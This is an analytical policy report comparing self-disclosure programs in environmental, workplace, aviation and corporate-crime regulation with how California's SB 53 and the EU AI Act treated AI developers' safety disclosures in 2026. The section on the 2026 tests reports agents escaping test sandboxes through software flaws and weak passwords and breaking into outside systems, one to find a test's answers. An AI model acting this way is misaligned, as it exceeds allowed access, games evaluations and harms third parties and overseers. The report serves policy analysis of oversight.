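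In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act to study when companies keep a promise to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. The results suggest that if an agency rewards companies for these promises by inspecting them less, the companies may become less likely to keep them.

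### Lighter scrutiny for joining a program

EPA's 33/50 program, which began in 1991, required less of companies than the Audit Policy, under which they have to admit a violation. EPA invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Participants had to file a plan, and more than 82% of them named specific targets, but EPA couldn't enforce those targets. Of the 10,167 companies invited, 1,294 joined.

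Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They found that regulators relaxed their scrutiny of companies that joined the EPA program, and that the prospect of this reward encouraged companies to join. EPA had called the program "enforcement neutral" and stated that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement.

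Participants in the EPA's 33/50 program may have deserved some of the lighter regulatory scrutiny they received. Innes and Sam found that the program reduced pollution. Participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 42.9% for other companies, but they may have been planning larger cuts anyway. Earlier researchers disagreed about the program's effect. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that it significantly reduced releases, while Vidovic and Khanna (2007) argued that the effect disappeared after they accounted for changes over time.

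Since 1982, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, has openly offered worksites an exemption from routine inspections in exchange for keeping comprehensive safety programs and low injury rates, through its Voluntary Protection Programs. OSHA selects sites by their record, which is consistent with Toffel and Short's finding that self-policing worked only at facilities with good records.

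In 2004 the GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that OSHA lacked the data "to fully assess the effectiveness of its voluntary compliance programs" (quoted in Toffel and Short). By then the exemption from routine inspections was more than twenty years old. In 2009 the GAO found that OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified worksites took part, so some unqualified worksites may have avoided routine inspections.

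Research on other voluntary programs is also discouraging. Darnall and Sides (2008) pooled studies of voluntary environmental programs and concluded that participants did no better than non-participants. One reason may be that joining can take little effort. EPA's WasteWise program, for example, let members choose how much time and money to invest, and Toffel and Short note that a member could do nothing more than fill out a short online registration form, so membership was not strong evidence of commitment.

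### Confidential reports in aviation and leniency for corporate crime

Air safety officials want to hear about near misses, which often leave no evidence except the memories of the people involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched its Aviation Safety Reporting Program in 1975. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns.

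The FAA waives fines and license suspensions for a person who reports an inadvertent violation to NASA within 10 days. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or people the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA learns about hazards it might otherwise miss, but it can't use the reports to decide which pilots to trust, because it doesn't know who wrote them.

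Aviation reporting is a popular model for other industries, but it too has had little official evaluation. In 2004, almost thirty years after the reporting began, the GAO found that the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for measuring its effectiveness.

The US Justice Department takes the opposite approach because it needs names and evidence. In March 2026 it released its first department-wide self-disclosure policy. Companies must disclose an offense, cooperate and remediate (Steptoe, *Recalibrating the Disclosure Decision*). In return, prosecutors may sign a non-prosecution agreement or decline to bring charges (Law360, *Navigating Self-Disclosures as a Regulated Financial Entity*). A company that avoids charges usually still has to give up its illegal profits, much as EPA can collect what a polluter saved by not complying.

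According to Law360, financial companies often fear that a disclosure will lead to more serious findings, but regulators are more willing to reduce penalties for conduct a company has reported. Lawyers who advise companies on whether to self-report wrote both articles from experience, and neither compares companies that reported misconduct with similar ones that did not.

| Program | What participants must do | What they receive | Main exclusions |
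|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Find, report and fix a violation | Gravity penalty cut by 75% or 100% | Serious harm and repeat violations |
| 33/50 | Pledge to cut emissions and file a plan | Officially publicity and technical help, in practice also lighter scrutiny | None for companies that EPA invited |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | Run a full safety program and keep injuries low | No routine inspections | Worksites with high injury rates |
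| Aviation Safety Reporting Program | Report a safety problem to NASA, within 10 days for a waiver | Confidentiality, and no fine or suspension | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and repeat violators |
| Justice Department policy | Disclose, cooperate and remediate | Possibly no prosecution | Aggravating circumstances, at prosecutors' discretion |

### Conditions that recur

A credible threat of inspection is the best-supported condition for making self-reporting work. In theory, a company that expects nobody to find a violation gains little by confessing. Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, and Short and Toffel found that closely watched ones were more likely to keep their promises. But a 2006 criminology study of the Audit Policy found no sign that inspections and enforcement made companies use it more. All of this research concerns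 American pollution law, where inspectors know what counts as a violation.

There is moderate evidence that agencies should consider a company's past record when they evaluate its self-reports. Toffel and Short's results support this strongly, but Stafford's show that regulators don't always consider that record. AI regulators would have few records to consult, because most developers have never been inspected.

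Reducing penalties for self-reported violations seems to work better than waiving them entirely. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship (2013) summarized a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties lowered both pollution and inspections. Immunity generally raised both, which made regulation more expensive. This is a single study, but it fits the theory that companies have less incentive to comply if they can confess without penalty.

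The EPA and Justice Department policies both include prompt correction, which makes sense because a reported leak does as much damage as an unreported one until someone fixes it. However, none of these studies compared programs with and without a quick-repair requirement, so the benefit of a 60-day deadline over a longer one is unknown.

The rule excluding serious and repeated cases has the least evidence behind it, although EPA, the FAA and the Justice Department all use some form of it. It stops companies from getting leniency by reporting a disaster or the same offense every year, but it also removes the reward for reporting the events a regulator most needs to know about.

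In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) draw on reporting systems in other high-risk fields to propose that AI companies be required to report a narrow set of severe events and allowed to report lesser ones voluntarily. Companies would then need no reward for reporting a disaster, and leniency could encourage them to report smaller failures that might warn of one. The safe harbors that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI would instead protect outside researchers and auditors acting in good faith. Compulsory reporting would still depend on regulators being able to discover severe events that companies failed to report.

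## How regulators have responded to AI developers' safety disclosures

In 2026, AI regulators had their first real chance to decide how to treat developers that report their own failures. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about serious testing incidents before the public heard of them, and by December the Commission was reportedly preparing to investigate both companies. Developers benefited more from openness before anything had gone wrong. California's lawmakers let them write their own safety standards, and EU officials spared some companies formal questions after talking to them informally.

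### How California made safety documents compulsory

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended that the state "trust but verify". In September 2025 Newsom signed a much narrower bill, SB 53, which FPF's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency.

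California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses internally. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

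The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders took part in them. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few specified ways, such as the model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

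SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. A developer with weak tests can comply by describing them accurately and following its own framework.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Because this ban isn't limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, it appears to cover voluntary risk reports too. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer writes that its bioweapon filters cover every user. The statement is probably illegal if its managers know that the filters are off for contractors, but probably legal if they checked the filters properly and missed a fault. A developer that never checked would have a weaker defense, because its belief has to be reasonable as well as sincere.

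California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic's eleven-month filter failure would probably fall outside the definition unless someone used the gap to cause serious harm, so the law probably didn't require the company to disclose it.

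### How much California has to take on trust

Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. An earlier version would also have required developers to publish their assessments of models they use internally. Under the final law, developers send summaries of those assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, normally every three months.

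Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties. If the attorney general found one violation in ten, a developer that broke a rule once would pay at most $100,000 on average, or 0.02% of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. The damage to the developer's reputation might well matter more than the fine.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This is a serious weakness because, in research on self-reporting in other industries, a credible threat of inspection was the best-supported condition for success. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report serious dangers or violations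 of the law.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law goes further by naming development, as well as release, as a possible trigger for its rules, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary. The main disclosure duties still begin at release, but the commentary identifies assessments of internal use and annual outside audits as indirect controls on what happens before then.

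### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and hacking among the dangers they must address.

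These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, which is about a thousand times California's maximum for one violation.

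During the year without enforcement, the legal duty to disclose had only a limited effect. In March 2026, an EU official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The companies held back even on the training-data summary, which was already compulsory.

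Independent experts drew up a code of practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and the EU published it in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Signing is voluntary and doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories agree to produce a safety framework and a report on each model, much like the documents that leading developers already published.

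The Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, which gives them more legal certainty and less paperwork. Other companies may face more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. Under the AI Act, the Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing is easy, however, so a signature deserves trust only to the extent that the AI Office checks whether the company follows the code.

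### What spared some companies a formal request

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Other accounts give August 29, the day the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests.

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One concerned the safety and security of advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Only the summary was compulsory, so a company that was late with it may have avoided a request by cooperating in other ways.

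Virkkunen similarly explained that the requests about safety did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is the clearest sign so far of a regulator treating AI developers more lightly because they shared information. But the companies shared it with officials in private, so the public and investors learned little from it. The benefit to the companies was also modest, since a request is only an early step in an inquiry.

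### Did developers' disclosures shape the law?

In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature notes that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. It concludes that reporting has to be mandatory. Lawmakers therefore had a format to copy from the good disclosures, and a reason to make it compulsory because others were poor.

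It is harder to say whether those disclosures also led to less strict laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 entrusts developers with designing their own risk management because they hold much of the relevant expertise. A legislature could do that because it thinks well of developers or because it lacks its own experts. The committee's analysis says the bill's audits and penalties were cut back because of opponents' concerns, so political pressure may explain the less strict rules better than trust does.

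Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Critics suspect that large developers support such rules because rivals will find them harder to comply with. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear.

The argument makes some economic sense. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 0.01% for one with $44 billion, roughly what Anthropic was on course to bring in during 2026. A developer that already publishes long system cards also has less new work to do than one that doesn't.

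SB 53 does little to hurt small competitors, because companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from its main duties. Legislators raised that threshold from $100 million during the debate. The objection that the law hurts competitors is stronger for large rivals that had disclosed little before, such as Meta and xAI. Established developers may also prefer a mild law that requires what they already do to a strict one that they would otherwise face. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence of its motives, because public spirit and self-interest would both have led it to support the law.

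People also move between these companies and the bodies that advise on regulating them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's 2025 policy report and is a co-author of *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic. One of that report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another co-author has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves give readers a reason to look for evidence from people outside this small group, though they don't show that anyone slanted the advice.

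### What happened in the 2026 tests

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent found an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment and used it to reach the internet, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The models then broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. OpenAI disclosed the incident later that month.

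Anthropic responded by reviewing its records of more than 141,000 test runs, and announced on July 30 that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. The models got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests, for leaving the models connected to the internet, and said that Claude had not tried to escape. By September 9 Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

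OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission before they announced the incidents publicly, an official told reporters, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. It is unclear whether they had to. The AI Act already required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the Commission couldn't yet punish them for failing to do so, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers models that are still being tested. The incidents probably didn't meet most of the definitions of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53, because they caused no reported death or injury. Even a compulsory report would have gone to officials in confidence, so the public announcements were largely voluntary.

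Anthropic's announcement is better evidence of candor than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI couldn't count on keeping it secret. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old test runs, and it was still trying to reach some of the organizations involved when it disclosed them. The incidents might have gone undetected much longer if Anthropic hadn't looked. But it began looking only after OpenAI's incident, when regulators and journalists were likely to ask every developer about similar incidents.

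OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. According to a Huxiu commentary, the company published a fuller report on August 26 that described several kinds of misbehavior by the models. Outside safety experts found, according to the same commentary, that staff had noticed unusual communications in May but let training continue. A regulator can learn more about OpenAI's management from that finding than from the break-in itself.

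### From voluntary documents to planned investigations

Before the incidents, the European Commission had treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently. In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier praised OpenAI for offering access to a new model and said that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). IAPP reported that Regnier also warned that the Commission would use its new powers from August to get access to Anthropic's Mythos if necessary.

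By the time those powers took effect, the EU was adding 38 people to the AI Office and had launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing that report, says both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Hardwareluxx repeats the claim but also attributes it to Euronews, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Commission has said publicly only that it sent requests for information.

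According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether any had affected European businesses, and how each company had changed its risk assessments since. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on November 24. If this account is right, it shows the limits of voluntary disclosure fairly well, because the regulator wanted information beyond what the companies had chosen to disclose.

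A reply to a formal request carries more legal risk than a blog post. Mondaq explains that each request must warn the company of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though it might wait until January. Stanciuc (2026) reported the same position on December 6 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had not announced any proceedings by then, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

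The Commission may have trouble acting under the AI Act, which excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the law, complain that this leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Regnier disagrees and says the Commission can act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Commission could also argue that a company failed to assess the risks of its internal research, and cite the break-in as evidence.

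### Punishment for the incident or for reporting it

Meta and Google offer a comparison for judging whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have been better off staying silent. Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. On September 18, seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Google acknowledged that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

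| Developer | When the incident became public | Reported EU response by December 6 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Two requests for information, formal investigation planned |
| Anthropic | July 30 | Two requests for information, formal investigation planned |
| Meta | August | No investigation reported |
| Google | September 18 | No investigation reported |

The two developers that disclosed first are the two that reportedly face formal investigations over the testing incidents, but this is weak evidence that they were penalized for disclosing early. The Commission doesn't publish the names of companies that receive requests, so Google and Meta may have received them too. OpenAI's incident was unusually serious, because its agent broke out through an unknown flaw. And a regulator with around 125 staff may have started with the cases it heard about first.

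The Commission's reported questions concern the break-ins and the companies' controls, which suggests that it is investigating the incidents rather than the disclosures. But a regulator can discourage disclosure unintentionally. Suppose ten developers each have one incident. Five report theirs, and the regulator finds out about one of the other five. If it investigates every incident it knows about, all five developers that reported face an investigation, compared with one of the five that didn't. Even though the regulator treats every known incident alike, developers learn that reporting an incident makes an investigation more likely.

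To avoid this, the Commission would have to give visible credit for early reporting, for example by reducing a fine. It has not yet had the opportunity, because it has not fined anyone over the incidents. OpenAI's earlier offer of model access doesn't seem to have spared the company an investigation, although the Commission may still take the offer into account.

### Holding developers to their own words

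In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public complaint under SB 53 that a developer had violated its own safety framework. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring protection against misaligned behavior for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

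Public frameworks allowed an ordinary reader to check the two documents against each other. But the complaint also shows why a developer might prefer a vague framework. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so every precise promise adds a way to violate the law. Anthropic's separate compliance framework may let it make more ambitious promises in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy without making each one a legal duty, though a false statement about following them could still break the law.

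Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety documentation for it until April. That August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the pledge it had made at the Seoul summit. Google defended its record, and no authority penalized it, because the pledge had no legal force. A large developer that released a model to the public in California this way would violate SB 53, a state law that requires a transparency report by the release date. The developer could try to argue that an "experimental" release didn't count, since the law exempts access given mainly for developing or testing a model.

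### Action against false claims about AI

US authorities have long been able to punish companies for lying to investors or customers, and they have used these powers against exaggerated claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and the Justice Department accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when human workers were making them.

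The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, is closer to AI safety. The agency alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had exaggerated how well its AI could tell weapons from harmless items. A settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Anyone could test Evolv's claim by carrying a knife through a scanner, but authorities would find it much harder to prove that a developer had misstated the chance of its model deceiving people or helping a terrorist.

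All these companies made their products sound better than they were. The cases show that the authorities will act on simple, checkable lies about AI, but they show little else, because none of them concerned a frontier developer's account of catastrophic risk.

In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the SEC's main antifraud rule over a fact a company left out, unless the omission made something else the company said misleading. A developer that publishes nothing about its filters therefore runs less risk under that rule than one that praises them and omits a known fault. This difference should make voluntary statements more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend fewer of them.

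### Washington's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's main dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was about how the military could use its models, rather than about Anthropic's openness on safety. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon then designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary sabotage American systems.

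Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

Safety disclosure seems to have played little part in the designation. The Pentagon objected to limits on use, and the same week it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which also publishes system cards and a safety framework. The judge cited complaints in government records about Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", so the company's public statements about the dispute probably mattered. Those statements are a form of openness, but they aren't safety disclosures such as test results or incident reports.

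Disclosure may have had more influence on a separate set of export restrictions, which the US government lifted in June 2026. The New Indian Express reported that US export control orders had held up the EU's testing of Mythos, which took months. Anthropic had drawn attention to the model's hacking ability in April, when it announced that it would not release an early version to the general public. The announcement gave officials who read it a reason to worry about foreign access. But US government testers also examine Anthropic's models, so officials might have reached the same decision even if the company had published nothing.

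These measures also came from the Pentagon and export officials, whose concerns differ from a safety regulator's. A developer can earn one authority's confidence and lose another's through the same conduct. California's legislature welcomed Anthropic's support for SB 53, while the White House's adviser cited the company's lobbying as a reason for suspicion.

### Safe harbors for developers that report

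Members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous model behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, according to CNA. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking reasonable care.

A safe harbor could encourage companies to report more than the law requires. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some civil lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. In return, developers would have to publish model cards and design specifications and keep them up to date. The bill would not cover recklessness or fraud.

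Reducing developers' liability in exchange for safety disclosures rewards what they publish more than how they act, so it would attract careless developers as well as careful ones. It could also weaken the pressure liability puts on companies to make their products safe. A safe harbor tied to particular incidents, like the EPA's Audit Policy, would at least require the company to admit a specific problem and fix it.

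The size of the discount matters too. Let *P* be the penalty for an incident, *q* the chance that a regulator discovers an unreported one, *r* the share of the penalty that a company pays if it reports, and *C* an extra penalty for concealment. Ignoring damage to its reputation, a company has a financial reason to report when:

*r* × *P* < *q* × (*P* + *C*)

Suppose the only penalty for an incident is $100 million and the regulator discovers three in ten unreported incidents. Silence then costs a company $30 million on average. Halving the penalty for companies that report would still leave them paying $50 million, so they would stay silent. The regulator could make reporting cheaper than silence by either cutting the penalty for companies that report to below $30 million or keeping the 50% discount and adding a penalty of more than $67 million for concealment. The second approach preserves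 more of the punishment for the incident itself.

Both approaches depend on *q*, the chance that the regulator discovers an unreported incident. If the regulator discovered only one in twenty, the extra penalty would have to exceed $900 million to have the same effect. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, while the EU's fines could reach the required amount for the largest developers. Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of discovery if their contracts let them tell regulators what they find.

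A safe harbor that reduces penalties for AI developers who disclose incidents would also need a clear definition of an incident, as pollution law already has for leaks. Regulators haven't yet agreed whether a model that escapes its sandbox during testing breaks any rule, and a company gains little from a reduced penalty if the penalty might never apply.

### AI items in securities filings

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that listed companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, was skeptical of adding disclosure rules for each new technology and thought existing rules on materiality could cover AI.

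The committee's proposal would make filings easier to compare and would show investors who is responsible. But it would probably reveal few safety failures, because it keeps the materiality test. A company worth $1.5 trillion could decide, perhaps correctly, that an eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters was too small to affect its share price.

A disclosure item modeled on the Dodd-Frank rule for mines could require each listed developer to report every quarter how many safety incidents it had notified authorities of, how many days an important safeguard was off, and any penalties, whether or not investors would consider them material.

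But developers would mostly be counting their own incidents, so a company with poor monitoring could report the best figures. The SEC would need a common definition of each item and an outside check on the count, perhaps by auditors with access to logs. Its rules would also not cover OpenAI while it stays private, whereas SB 53 and the EU AI Act apply to both public and private developers.
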